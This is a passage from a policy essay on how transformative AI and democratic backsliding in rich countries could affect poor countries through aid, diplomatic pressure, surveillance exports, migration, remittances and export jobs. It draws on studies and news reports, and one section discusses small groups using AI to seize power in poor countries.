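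Records for other causes of death are much less complete. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed*, by development advocate Lauren Dobson-Hughes, says the cuts have closed more than 1,300 health and family planning clinics, and collects press reports of people who died after losing care. In South Sudan, a woman with cholera died in a canoe on the way to a distant hospital, two weeks after her local clinic had closed. The clinic could have treated her with fluids that cost 62 cents a bag. The Center for Global Development cites rising deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia and from malaria in northern Cameroon.

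Such reports are good evidence that the cuts have killed people, but they are not enough to establish how many. Most of the poorest countries do not register every death, and the cuts also ended some of the programmes that collected data. Brown notes that fewer people died in Egypt in May 2025 than in May 2024, but Egypt is a middle-income country with little HIV or malaria, so one month of its data is almost no evidence about the cuts' effect on deaths.

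### What transformative AI would add

If AI makes donors much richer, they could help more people without making any greater sacrifice. In 2025 the committee's members gave 0.26% of their combined national income, which was about $67 trillion. Suppose AI doubled that income. The result would depend on the share they chose to give:

| Share of national income given | Aid after incomes double |
|---|---|
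| 0.10% | $134 billion |
| 0.26%, as in 2025 | $349 billion |
| 0.70%, the United Nations target | $939 billion |

Past growth did not make donors more generous. In the early 1960s they gave about 0.5% of their income in aid. Their income per person has more than tripled since then, while the share they give has roughly halved. Total aid still rose for most of that time, so a boom could help poor countries even if donors gave a smaller share of their income, as long as that share fell more slowly than their income rose.

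Voters who had lost their jobs would want aid money spent at home, though it could not do much for them. If the United States cancelled all its remaining aid and shared out the savings, each American would get about $85 a year. But Americans tend to guess that aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when it is actually around 1%, so a politician can present it as a large sum stolen from the unemployed.

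Heinrich, Kobayashi and Bryant found in 2016 that Europeans became less willing to help the poor abroad during economic downturns. Because total public spending usually rises in a crisis, they argue that governments cut aid then because voters care less about it. The OECD notes that total aid nevertheless grew through the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Covid-19 pandemic. AI could combine rising national income with widespread job losses, which none of these episodes did. Voters' support for aid would probably depend on whether they shared in the gains. In 1995 Alain Noël and Jean-Philippe Thérien found that countries with generous, universal welfare states also gave more aid, perhaps because the same beliefs about fairness supported both. This is modest evidence that rich countries that manage their own inequality well will treat foreigners better.

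### A global dividend

A dividend paid directly to people everywhere could in principle bypass both aid budgets and the governments that control them. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, has proposed a global dividend to share the gains from AI. Earlier, in 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Companies have little to lose by making such a promise while those profits seem unlikely.

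Suppose a company promised 20% of any profit above 1% of the world's annual output, which is now about $120 trillion. If its profits reached 2% of output, or $2.4 trillion, it would owe $240 billion, more than all the aid that members of the OECD's aid committee gave in 2025. Split equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that would be $29 each. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get $300 a year, enough to change many of their lives. A universal dividend may attract more political support, but it would do far less for the poorest per dollar.

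Past transfers between countries give little reason to expect rich countries to agree to this. The United Nations adopted its 0.7% aid target in 1970, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it in 2025. During the pandemic, the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because rich countries had bought the early supply.

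Companies can also change their promises once keeping them becomes expensive. From 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter of the company. That stake could fund a great deal of charity, but the non-profit's board will decide how much of the money reaches poor countries.

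Large transfers between countries have lasted in the European Union, where some poorer members have received more than 2% of their national income in a year. Those members vote on the common budget, and richer members want access to their markets. People in Malawi would have no such influence over the company or government that paid their dividend.

A fund that owned shares would be safer than a yearly payment, because nobody would have to approve the money each year. It would work best if companies handed over the shares before they were worth trillions. The fund would still depend on the laws of the country where the companies were based. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. A government that had stopped respecting its own courts could also freeze a global dividend fund, and most of the fund's owners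 would be foreigners who could not vote that government out.

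## Outside pressure on abusive governments and the sale of surveillance technology

A democracy that wants a foreign government to free prisoners or hold a fair election can attach conditions to aid and trade, impose sanctions, publicise abuses, send election observers, or pay local journalists, lawyers and campaigners. A weakened democracy might stop doing these things or do them for worse reasons. How much people abroad would lose depends on how well these methods work now, and their results have been mixed.

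### Leverage and linkage

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish two sources of Western influence. Leverage is the power to punish. A government is exposed to it if it is poor, depends on Western aid or markets and has no other patron. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the West through trade, migration, education, media and civic groups.

In Kenya, donors had leverage but little linkage. They suspended new aid in November 1991, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. He then won two elections amid serious violence and stayed in office until 2002. Slovakia had dense ties to western Europe and wanted to join the European Union. In 1997 the European Commission judged it unfit to begin membership talks, citing its treatment of the opposition and of the Hungarian and Roma minorities. The prime minister, Vladimír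 Mečiar, lost power after an election the next year, and by 1999 the Commission considered the political conditions met.

Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes from the early 1990s to 2008 that held elections but tilted them heavily in their own favor. Nearly all those with extensive ties to the West became democratic. Elsewhere, the outcome depended more on the strength of the ruling party and the state, and Western leverage alone was rarely enough to bring democracy.

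A rich country whose democracy decays keeps its leverage, because its market and banks are as large as before, but it uses them differently. Linkage depends on millions of people who study, trade and work abroad, so it could shrink even if no government set out to reduce it.

### Conditions on aid

The effects of aid are hard to learn by comparing countries that get more with countries that get less, because donors may reward governments that are already reforming or try to help the worst cases. *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov, 2017) avoids this problem by using the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, in an order set in advance, and the state that chairs it from July to December has extra influence over the next aid budget. When a former colonial power held that slot, its former colonies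 received more EU aid on average, regardless of their own conduct.

The extra aid improved human rights and democracy, but these gains faded soon after the aid declined. Carnegie and Marinov attribute the improvement to the conditions attached to the aid.

In *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, a preliminary paper, Iannantuoni (2021) reran the analysis on the same data. The chairmanship raised aid by about 16%, which improved a 14-point index of freedoms such as speech, movement and voting by about 0.3 points. The extra aid had no significant effect on the Polity democracy score or on a human rights score that adjusts for monitors becoming stricter over time. That human rights score mostly covers torture, killing and political imprisonment, so the aid may have loosened restrictions without reducing violence.

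The bonus was also less consistent than the average suggests. Iannantuoni estimated that 49 of 109 former colonies received less aid when their former ruler held the chair. The result may therefore apply to only a few countries.

Aid in general seems to do little for democracy. The World Bank economist Stephen Knack compared total aid with democracy ratings from the 1970s to 2000 and found no sign that countries that received more aid became more democratic, according to AidData's *Perceptions matter*.

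### Money for elections, courts and campaigners

Democracy aid pays for work such as election monitoring, training for judges and support for civic groups. In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007) separated this aid from the rest of USAID's budget. They found that an extra $10 million in a year raised a country's score on a 13-point democracy scale by about 0.26, while other American aid had no detectable effect.

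That gain is large compared with the average country's progress of 0.04 points a year, but the average country received only $2.3 million a year, which implies a gain of about 0.06 points. The estimate held up when the researchers accounted for the possibility that USAID sent its money to countries that were already democratizing.

In one unfavourable result, *Vanderbilt research finds US assistance for democracy building works* (Vanderbilt University, 2005) links American spending on human rights programmes to more reported violations. Groups with foreign money may find and report more abuses, which would be a sign that the programmes worked, but the figures cannot show whether this explains the rise. In Kosovo, O'Brien-Udry found that aid projects for marginalised groups lowered people's trust in their local and national governments, and warns that such projects may strengthen parties hostile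 to minorities.

The favourable American result also weakened over time. *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect fell dramatically after 2001. According to figures Democracy Digest quotes from a study commissioned by USAID, each $10 million raised V-Dem's electoral index, rescaled to 100, by 7 points between 1992 and 2000, but by only a third of a point between 2001 and 2014. Relative to the length of the scale, the 7-point gain is about three times the 2007 estimate, which casts doubt on the size of the early effect but not on the decline.

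Democracy aid still did some good after 2001 in countries about halfway to democracy. It did less where democracy was already eroding, and less where the United States was also giving a lot of security aid, perhaps because the US government cared more about keeping the ruler on its side in those countries.

### Shaming, trade and sanctions

Governments tend to condemn abuses publicly where it helps least. Condemning an adversary is easy and popular at home but often backfires, according to the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work?*, while criticism of an ally carries more weight because the critic has something to withhold. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* reports that human rights groups can change what states do if they have the right partners. Snyder (2019) reviewed the research and found "at best tenuous support" for relying on shame.

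In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She recorded criticism of their governments by Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN's human rights commission. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, for instance by holding elections, although in her simplest model the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Killings, torture and disappearances did not clearly fall at any point in the following ten years, and sometimes rose.

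A leader can pass a law more easily than control every police station, and some rulers use violence to cancel out a concession. Robert Mugabe let Zimbabwe vote in 2008, and his supporters then beat and tortured opponents until the opposition candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew. Campaigners may also criticize a government because they expect violence, so that the criticism comes before the violence without causing it. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this, but advises particular caution about the corrected results on violence.

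She had earlier found more encouraging results for trade agreements that let a partner withdraw benefits over abuses. Among fairly repressive states, membership of such an agreement raised the chance of an improvement within a year by about 6 percentage points, to around half. Human rights treaties, and trade agreements that mentioned rights but carried no penalty, made no detectable difference. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, object that this kind of research neglects how countries join. Governments that sign strict agreements may already have meant to behave better.

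Outsiders also tend to have goals besides human rights. President Clinton announced in 1999 that Mauritania would get American trade benefits, partly because its human rights record had improved. But its government had also recognised Israel and cut ties with Iraq, as ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* notes.

Broad economic sanctions have a worse record. A standard dataset lists 40 successes in 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 in 1997 and accepted only five. Dursun Peksen found in 2009 that governments under sanctions tended to become more violent towards their own people.

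### What changed in Qatar

Before the 2022 World Cup, most of Qatar's workers were migrants under a sponsorship system called kafala. They could not change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. In 2014 trade unionists filed a complaint at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. After Qatar agreed to a reform programme, the ILO closed the case in November 2017 and opened an office in Doha the next year. The figures in the table come from the ILO.

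| Change in law | What happened in practice |
|---|---|
| From 2018, most workers could leave the country without permission; domestic workers followed in 2020 | Employers could still report a worker for "absconding", which could lead to arrest and deportation |
| From 2020, workers could change jobs without permission | The government approved about 350,000 moves in two years, but many employers still demanded a release letter or retaliated |
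| From 2021, a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals ($275) a month, plus food and housing | Basic pay rose for about 280,000 people, but many workers still complained of unpaid wages |
| From 2021, a longer summer ban on midday work outdoors | Clinics treated 351 workers for heat illness in summer 2022, down from 1,520 in 2020, but officials rarely investigated unexplained deaths |

Migrants still cannot form trade unions, and Amnesty International reported a year after the tournament that progress had largely stalled.

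Outside pressure was not the only reason for Qatar's labour reforms. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states imposed a blockade on Qatar, which then needed allies elsewhere, and Qatar reached its agreement with the ILO five months later. Saudi Arabia made it easier for workers to change jobs in 2021, long before it won the right to host a World Cup. But Qatar went further than most of its neighbours, under a programme negotiated with its critics, so pressure probably explains a good part of the change in law. It explains less of the change on building sites, which depended on inspectors and labour courts.

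Most of the pressure on Qatar came from unions, reporters and campaign groups rather than democratic governments. Western governments wanted Qatar's gas, and the United States also wanted the use of an air base there. In December 2022 Belgian police seized about €1.5 million in cash while investigating whether Qatar and Morocco had bribed members of the European Parliament. Both countries deny bribery. If the rich democracies decayed, workers in Doha might be hurt more by the loss of those countries' free press and unions than by the loss of their diplomacy.

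### When democracies help the abuser

All this assumes that democracies mostly use their influence for good. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and backed Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire for decades. Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu found in 2015 that when American military aid to Colombia rose, attacks by paramilitaries who colluded with the army increased more in districts with military bases than in those without. People in such places might be better off with less American influence.

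There is some evidence that people can benefit when an abusive government loses its foreign patron. When the Cold War ended, the superpowers lost interest in many of their African clients, and most of the continent's one-party states held multiparty elections within about five years. But Western donors were also demanding elections at the time, so the loss of support was not the only pressure on these governments.

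A weakened democracy is more likely to keep supplying arms to abusive governments and stop pressing them over their abuses, because legislatures and courts restrain arms deals. American law forbids aid to foreign military units credibly linked to gross human rights abuses. Congress also makes part of Egypt's $1.3 billion in yearly military aid conditional on human rights, though presidents of both parties have often waived the condition. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, it exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel but not funding for election monitors and journalists.

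### American democracy support since 2025

USAID's democracy programmes mostly ended with the rest of the agency. The administration also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that Congress funds to support civic groups abroad, but the endowment seems to have survived because it is independent of the executive. It sued, in August 2025 a judge ordered the government to release money, and Congress gave it $315 million for 2026, the same as before.

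American diplomacy has changed too. In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies not to comment on the fairness of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear interest in doing so. A month later, the State Department published a much shorter edition of its human rights reports, which researchers and asylum courts around the world rely on.

It is too early to measure what this has done to rights abroad. If the estimate for 2001 to 2014 still holds, a country that lost $10 million a year in democracy aid would fall only about a third of a point on a 100-point scale, too little to notice in a year or two of ratings. Individual cases are easier to find. In February 2025, Serbian police searched the offices of several civic groups, and prosecutors cited American officials' claims that USAID money had been misused.

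Brazil's case is more worrying because the United States used economic pressure. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup, under a law meant for human rights abusers and corrupt officials. It also raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and the United States lifted the sanctions in December. Brazil has a large economy and other customers for its exports, but a small country that sold most of its exports to the United States might have given in.

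The European Commission has proposed raising EU aid from 0.11% of members' income to 0.14% in its budget for 2028 to 2034, according to the think tank Bruegel. But European governments may reduce the total. ECDPM's *A companion guide to the Global Europe instrument proposal* also identifies a conflict in the plan between the EU's short-term interests and its commitment to human rights.

### Who sells surveillance technology

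Foreign companies can also make repression easier. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja and his colleagues, who had earlier linked facial recognition to less unrest inside China, counted about 200 export deals for the technology by Chinese companies and about 130 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. Their institutions also tended to decline around the time they bought it. American AI exports showed no such tilt towards autocracies.

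The timing suggests that rulers expect cameras to be useful, but it doesn't prove that the cameras caused the harm, since a ruler who is already planning a crackdown might buy them first.

The supplier's staff sometimes help governments spy on their critics. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Ugandan security officials asked Huawei technicians for help after failing for days to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition leader. The technicians got in, and the police used what they learned to stop Wine's planned rallies and arrest him with dozens of supporters. The newspaper also reported that Huawei employees helped Zambia's government locate bloggers who ran a news site critical of it, and that the police arrested them.

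Huawei denied the report. The newspaper found no evidence that executives in China knew of the work, or that the company's equipment was unusually suited to it. Yoweri Museveni still rules Uganda, but Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost the 2021 election by a wide margin despite having access to opponents' phones, and left office.

Companies in democracies also sell such tools. The Israeli firm NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware, which can take over a phone without its owner touching anything, to governments that used it against journalists and opposition politicians. In 2021 the United States restricted American companies' dealings with NSO. Such controls depend on an executive branch that wants to enforce them, so democratic backsliding could weaken them without any new law.

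### Will AI-assisted coups come to poor countries first?

Some people who work on AI risk argued in 2026 that small groups will use advanced AI to seize power in developing countries before they try it in the United States or China. Poor countries will depend on foreign models that they cannot inspect or replace. A foreign company or government could help a local faction take over in return for minerals or political support, much as the United Fruit Company encouraged the American-backed coup in Guatemala. Once the methods had worked there, others could use them in rich countries.

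Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon and several other countries, all far poorer than the established democracies. If plotters everywhere start using AI for planning, propaganda and lists of people to arrest, the first successful AI-assisted coup will probably happen in a country like these. A milder form has already occurred in Uganda and Zambia, where incumbents drew on foreign expertise to help them stay in power.

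A coup in a poor country often needs only a few hundred soldiers, so AI may add little to the risk of one. The greater danger is AI that replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Replacing them would take large numbers of drones or robots, reliable networks and people to maintain them, and the richest states will have those first. A ruler who rented an automated force from abroad would also depend on a supplier who could switch it off. For citizens, this might only shift control over them from their own ruler to the foreign supplier.

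The coup in Guatemala fits the claim that protections stop at the border, but it does not suggest that methods tried abroad soon return home. United Fruit lobbied for the coup, but the CIA organised it on the orders of an elected American president. A week after the Guatemalan president resigned, the American government sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. One part of the government was restraining the company at home while another helped it abroad. The historian Alfred McCoy gives a better example of methods returning, tracing some American domestic surveillance during the First World War to techniques that colonial police had developed in the Philippines.

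### Whom Anthropic's limits protected

Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department is a recent test of whether protections extend to people abroad. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

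Anthropic's limit on surveillance did not cover people abroad. On 26 February, Dario Amodei wrote that the company supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but objected to mass surveillance at home. A company statement the next day described the forbidden practice as surveillance of Americans. Since 2024, Anthropic's policies had also let selected American agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and added similar wording that protects "U.S. persons and nationals".

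The word "lawful" does little to protect foreigners. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Foreigners would have gained more from the limit on autonomous weapons, since American forces mostly fight abroad. But Amodei defended that limit mainly by arguing that today's AI is not reliable enough, so the limit could lapse as the technology improves.

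The dispute concerned only what the American government could do with Claude. Anthropic's usage policy forbids ordinary customers in any country from using its models for government censorship or for surveillance that violates civil liberties. If Uganda's police bought access in the usual way, they would face restrictions that an American intelligence agency would not. A ruler can avoid these rules by running a freely available model on local computers, though few poor states could do that on a large scale today.

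Suppliers sometimes enforce their rules against a powerful customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. It had opened a review after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft employees had also protested for months. As in Qatar, the pressure came mostly from reporters and workers who were free to publish and protest.

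## Migration, remittances and access to export markets

Migration and trade have had a firmer basis than aid and diplomatic pressure, which depend partly on goodwill. Employers in rich countries want foreign workers, and shoppers want cheap foreign goods. Transformative AI could weaken both motives, because if machines can do the work more cheaply than people, a Honduran roofer in Texas and a garment worker in Dhaka could both lose their jobs.

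### Employers as migrants' allies

Most migrants cannot vote where they work, so they rely on people who have influence there. Farmers, builders, hotels and care homes have lobbied for work visas for decades, even when most voters wanted less immigration. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay on AI and the global poor, points out that even Donald Trump is increasing the number of H-2B visas, which are for temporary workers outside farming. If machines did migrants' jobs, employers would have little reason to lobby, and politicians who wanted to close the border would meet less resistance.

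The political scientist Margaret Peters argued in 2017 that something like this has already happened. As American manufacturers automated, moved abroad or went out of business, fewer of them pressed for low-skilled immigration, and policy became stricter. In her account, policy can tighten even if voters become no more hostile to immigration, because those who already oppose it face less opposition.

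Machines have replaced migrants before. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in nearly half a million seasonal Mexican farm workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that ending the programme did not raise American farm wages. Growers bought machines such as tomato harvesters where they could, and grew less of some other crops.

For some years, though, until robots become cheap, AI might increase the demand for migrants. It is automating office work faster than roofing or care for the elderly. It also creates construction work, because data centres and power stations have to be built and people who get rich from AI may want bigger houses. Workers in countries like Honduras can't do these jobs remotely.

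The number of extra migrants employers want depends on how widely the gains from AI spread. If only a small group benefits, their spending might not create enough building work to replace the office jobs that AI destroyed, and the people who lost those jobs would compete for it. However, many former office workers could not do heavy manual labour, and ageing countries will need more carers. Employers could therefore want more migrants while unemployed voters want fewer.

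### What a worker gains by moving

Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016), in *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, compared wages in the United States and 42 developing countries, using data from around 2000. Migrants may be more skilled or ambitious than people who stay, so a simple comparison could exaggerate the gain. The economists therefore compared men aged 35 to 39 who had 9 to 12 years of schooling from the same home country, and then allowed for differences that the data did not record. They wanted to know

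place premium = wage in the United States ÷ wage the same person would earn at home

with both wages adjusted for local prices. For the median country, the ratio was at least 3.95. At that ratio, a man who earned $4,600 a year at home would earn about $18,200 in the United States. The minimum ranged from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. Regions with no legal barriers between them rarely have wage ratios above 1.5, so border policy probably accounts for much of the gap.

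*The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008), an earlier version of the research, concluded that letting someone move can reduce a household's poverty far more than most known antipoverty programmes at home. But the premium exists because American employers pay well for ordinary work. If AI halved the American wage in the example to $9,100, the ratio would fall to about 2, even with an open border.

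A visa lottery provides stronger evidence of how migration affects the family left behind. In 2013, 1.43 million Bangladeshi men applied for 30,000 temporary visas to do manual work in Malaysia, mostly on palm oil plantations, and the government chose the winners at random. Five years later, Mobarak, Sharif and Shrestha interviewed 3,512 applicants' households for *Returns to International Migration* (2021). By then 76% of the winners had gone abroad, compared with 19% of the losers, and winning had doubled household income. The paper's earlier version, *Returns to Low-Skilled International Migration* (2020), estimated that migration raised household consumption per person by 22%.

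Some winners never got the visas the government had promised to give them later. They had already invested in language lessons and job training, which earned them nothing in Bangladesh. A country that suddenly closed its border would impose the same loss on people preparing to move.

Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies, which employ millions of South Asians, are not liberal democracies. Mobarak and colleagues judge that migration to richer Asian countries contributes more to South Asia's development than migration to OECD countries. The decline of American democracy would hardly affect these migrants' jobs, but a robot that could harvest palm oil would badly hurt those who work on Malaysia's plantations.

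### The money that migrants send home

Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, more than four times all official aid, according to a United Nations report described in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). About 220 million senders supported 1.1 billion relatives, who spent three-quarters of the money on immediate needs such as food and shelter. The table shows some of the countries that depend most on remittances. Its 2023 figures come from *Sending Money Home* (Theodossiadis, Hassanali and Norrlid, 2026), a briefing from Sweden's aid agency.

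| Country | Remittances as a share of GDP | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Tonga | 41% | 2023 |
| Tajikistan | 39% | 2023 |
| Lebanon | 31% | 2023 |
| Honduras | 30% | 2025 |
| El Salvador | 28% | 2025 |
| Samoa | 28% | 2023 |
| Nicaragua | 27% | 2025 |

Not all remittances come from democracies. The United States was the largest source in 2024, at $103 billion, but the United Arab Emirates came second with $58 billion, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*. Most of Tajikistan's migrants work in Russia.

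Remittances reduce poverty, though they do not go mainly to the poorest. Theodossiadis and colleagues cite a study of 130 developing countries in which a 10% rise in remittances per person was associated with a 1.3% fall in the poverty rate. An older study of 71 countries found a 3.5% fall. Only 13% of the poorest fifth of people receive money from abroad, compared with 21% of the richest fifth, partly because migrating is expensive. Theodossiadis and colleagues also cite International Monetary Fund research suggesting that a steady inflow can let governments put off reforms. In an unequal society, remittances may therefore help families while also relieving some of the pressure on rulers.

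### The American tax on remittances

In July 2025 Congress passed a 1% tax on money that people send abroad using cash, money orders or cashier's cheques. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Senders can avoid it by paying from an American bank account or card.

A Honduran roofer in Texas might send his family $350 ten times a year, which is a typical pattern. If he pays in cash, the tax costs him $3.50 each time, or $35 a year. The average fee for a non-digital transfer is 7.3%, or about $26 each time, roughly seven times the tax. If he were deported, his family would lose the full $3,500 a year, which is 100 times the annual tax.

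The measured effects fit this arithmetic. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026) found no sign of a significant impact from the tax by June. In November, Carlos Serrano, chief economist of the bank BBVA México, also said the tax had had no effect (Montañez Romero, *Ven beneficio para remesas triunfo demócrata en EU*, 2026). He had feared much worse when politicians were discussing rates of 5% or 10%, and he thinks the new Democratic majorities in Congress may repeal the tax.

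Countries that receive remittances can also tax them. A bill in Colombia would withhold 3% of the remittances people receive, according to Ibañez Pita (2026), in *Quienes reciben remesas del exterior pagarían 3% de impuesto*. That is three times the American rate.

### The new limits on migration

Several rich countries have tightened their borders since late 2024, none of them because of AI:

- Canada announced in October 2024 that it would admit 395,000 new permanent residents in 2025 instead of 500,000.
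- The United States closed its southern border to most asylum seekers in January 2025. It banned or restricted travel from a growing list of countries from June, and in September set a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers.
- Britain stopped care homes from recruiting abroad in July 2025 and limited most new skilled-worker visas to graduate-level jobs.

The IDB reports that the American labour force had 730,000 fewer Mexican migrants in early 2026 than a year before, but about 360,000 more migrants from the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean. Yet remittances to the region reached a record $173.7 billion in 2025. The table compares remittance growth in 2025 with later figures from The Rio Times' *Mexico Remittances Stay Over US$5 Billion* (2026) and *Honduras Remittances Top US$10 Billion* (2026), and Prensa Libre's *Guatemala registra récord de remesas familiares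 en octubre del 2026* (2026).

| Country | Change in 2025 | Change in 2026, compared with the same period of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | −3.9% | +1.6% (September) |
| Guatemala | +18.7% | +5.3% (January to October) |
| Honduras | +27.1% | +11.3% (to 1 October) |

Much of the 2025 surge in remittances came from migrants who feared deportation, and so worked longer hours and sent their savings home. In 2026 a weak dollar meant they had to send more to cover the same bills. Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a research group in Washington, estimates that the share of income migrants sent rose from 15% to 18%, and that 750,000 fewer people will send money in 2026. People cannot keep drawing on their savings, so growth should slow further. In a study described in *La restricción migratoria amenaza las remesas* (Urías, 2026), the Friedrich Naumann Foundation also expects the limits on migration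 to reduce Central America's remittances after a delay.

Weaker demand for workers can also reduce how many people send money and how much they can afford to send, according to the United Nations report described by Global Issues. AI would probably hold back remittances mainly in this way, which could happen without any new limits on migration.

### How low-wage exports made countries richer

People who don't migrate can still sell their labor to rich countries by making goods for export. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) uses South Korea as its main example. The country exported textiles in the 1960s, then moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Its GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 by 2020. Low wages attracted the first foreign buyers. Workers and managers then learned skills in the factories and took them to other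 firms, and profits from simple goods helped pay for the machines needed to make more complex ones. South Korea also had capable institutions and American support, which many poor countries lack.

Automation would threaten this route once

cost of machine work in the rich country < foreign wage + shipping and tariffs

for the same amount of work. Suppose a garment worker abroad earns $3 a day, an American would earn $150, and shipping and tariffs add $4 to each day's output. A robot that costs $20 a day would easily replace the American but not the foreign worker, whose output costs $7. At $5 a day, the robot would replace both. Very low wages therefore protect poor countries' factories for longer, but only by keeping their workers poor.

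*We may miss the sweatshops* argues that once robots become cheap enough, the whole market will switch to them. People may pay extra for a human yoga teacher, but hardly anyone cares whether a person made their socks. Poor countries would then lose their main way of growing richer just as rich countries lost their main reason to admit migrants. Many poor countries would be left exporting raw materials, and because extraction would need few workers, whoever controlled the government could keep the proceeds. According to The Argument, this could encourage coups and endless violence.

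The essay offers two reasons for hope, both with little confidence. Poor countries could produce more for their own people, and AI could give them cheap expertise, education and health care. One reader replied that local communities could pool their money to buy a few robots and use the income to buy more. That might work where people have electricity, credit and secure property, but extractive governments tend to reserve these for their allies.

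Evidence from existing robots is mixed. Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries bought more from poorer countries after adopting robots, because they expanded and needed more parts. But Marius Faber found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the areas of Mexico most exposed to them. Clothing has been especially hard to automate because cloth bends and slips. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then closed both by 2020 and took some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia.

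Bangladesh has the most to lose, since clothing makes up more than four-fifths of its exports and employs about 4 million people. AI Frontiers cites a prediction that automation could eliminate up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. This is a guess about machines that do not yet work well, but even a much smaller loss would harm the workers, many of whom are women with few other options for paid work.

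### Call centres and software

Countries that export office work face a more immediate threat, because AI can already do much of that work without robots. India's technology industry exported about $224 billion of software and services in the year to March 2025. Call centres and other outsourced office work earned the Philippines about $38 billion in 2024 and employed 1.8 million people. AI Frontiers reported that India was expected to lose perhaps half a million outsourced office jobs within three years.

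Indian technology companies have shown signs of trouble, though it is hard to separate the effects of AI from ordinary business problems. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced about 12,000 job cuts in July 2025, but its chief executive denied that AI was the reason. In February 2026, shares in Indian technology companies fell sharply after Anthropic released new tools for automating office work. The fall is evidence that investors were worried, but it doesn't show that exports had declined.

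The Philippines would suffer both as a source of migrants and as an exporter of services. Its citizens abroad sent home a record $35.6 billion in 2025, although BusinessWorld's *OFW cash remittances’ share to GDP hits 25-year low* (2026) shows that the rest of the economy has grown faster. Nurses and sailors will probably keep their jobs for longer than call-centre staff. But if American companies replaced Manila's call centres with AI, the workers who lost their jobs would want to go abroad just as other countries were becoming more reluctant to take them.

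### Which of these harms need a weaker democracy?

An American bank can cancel a contract in Manila because AI is cheaper, even if Congress is strong and the courts are independent. Voters in a healthy democracy can also choose to admit fewer people, as Canada's government did under pressure over housing. *We may miss the sweatshops* expects American democracy, if it survives, to share AI's gains fairly well among Americans, but expects "the normal course of democratic politics" to fail poor people abroad because they have no vote.

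The foreign link in the argument can therefore claim only part of the damage:

harm from weaker democracy = total harm − harm that the same AI would cause under a healthy democracy

Suppose a country grants 100,000 work visas a year, and that with advanced AI it would grant 40,000 if its democratic institutions were healthy and 25,000 if they were weak. With weak institutions, migrants would lose 75,000 visas a year, but only 15,000 of those, or a fifth, because of democratic decline. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the table shows where weak institutions would probably make the most difference.

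| Harm | Could happen in a healthy democracy? | What weak institutions could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer work visas | Yes, if voters want it | Sudden bans by decree |
| Lost factory and call-centre orders | Yes, if machines are cheaper | Tariffs that the legislature never approved |
| A tax on remittances | Yes, as an ordinary law | Probably little |
| Deportation of settled workers | Yes, after a fair hearing | Removal without a hearing |

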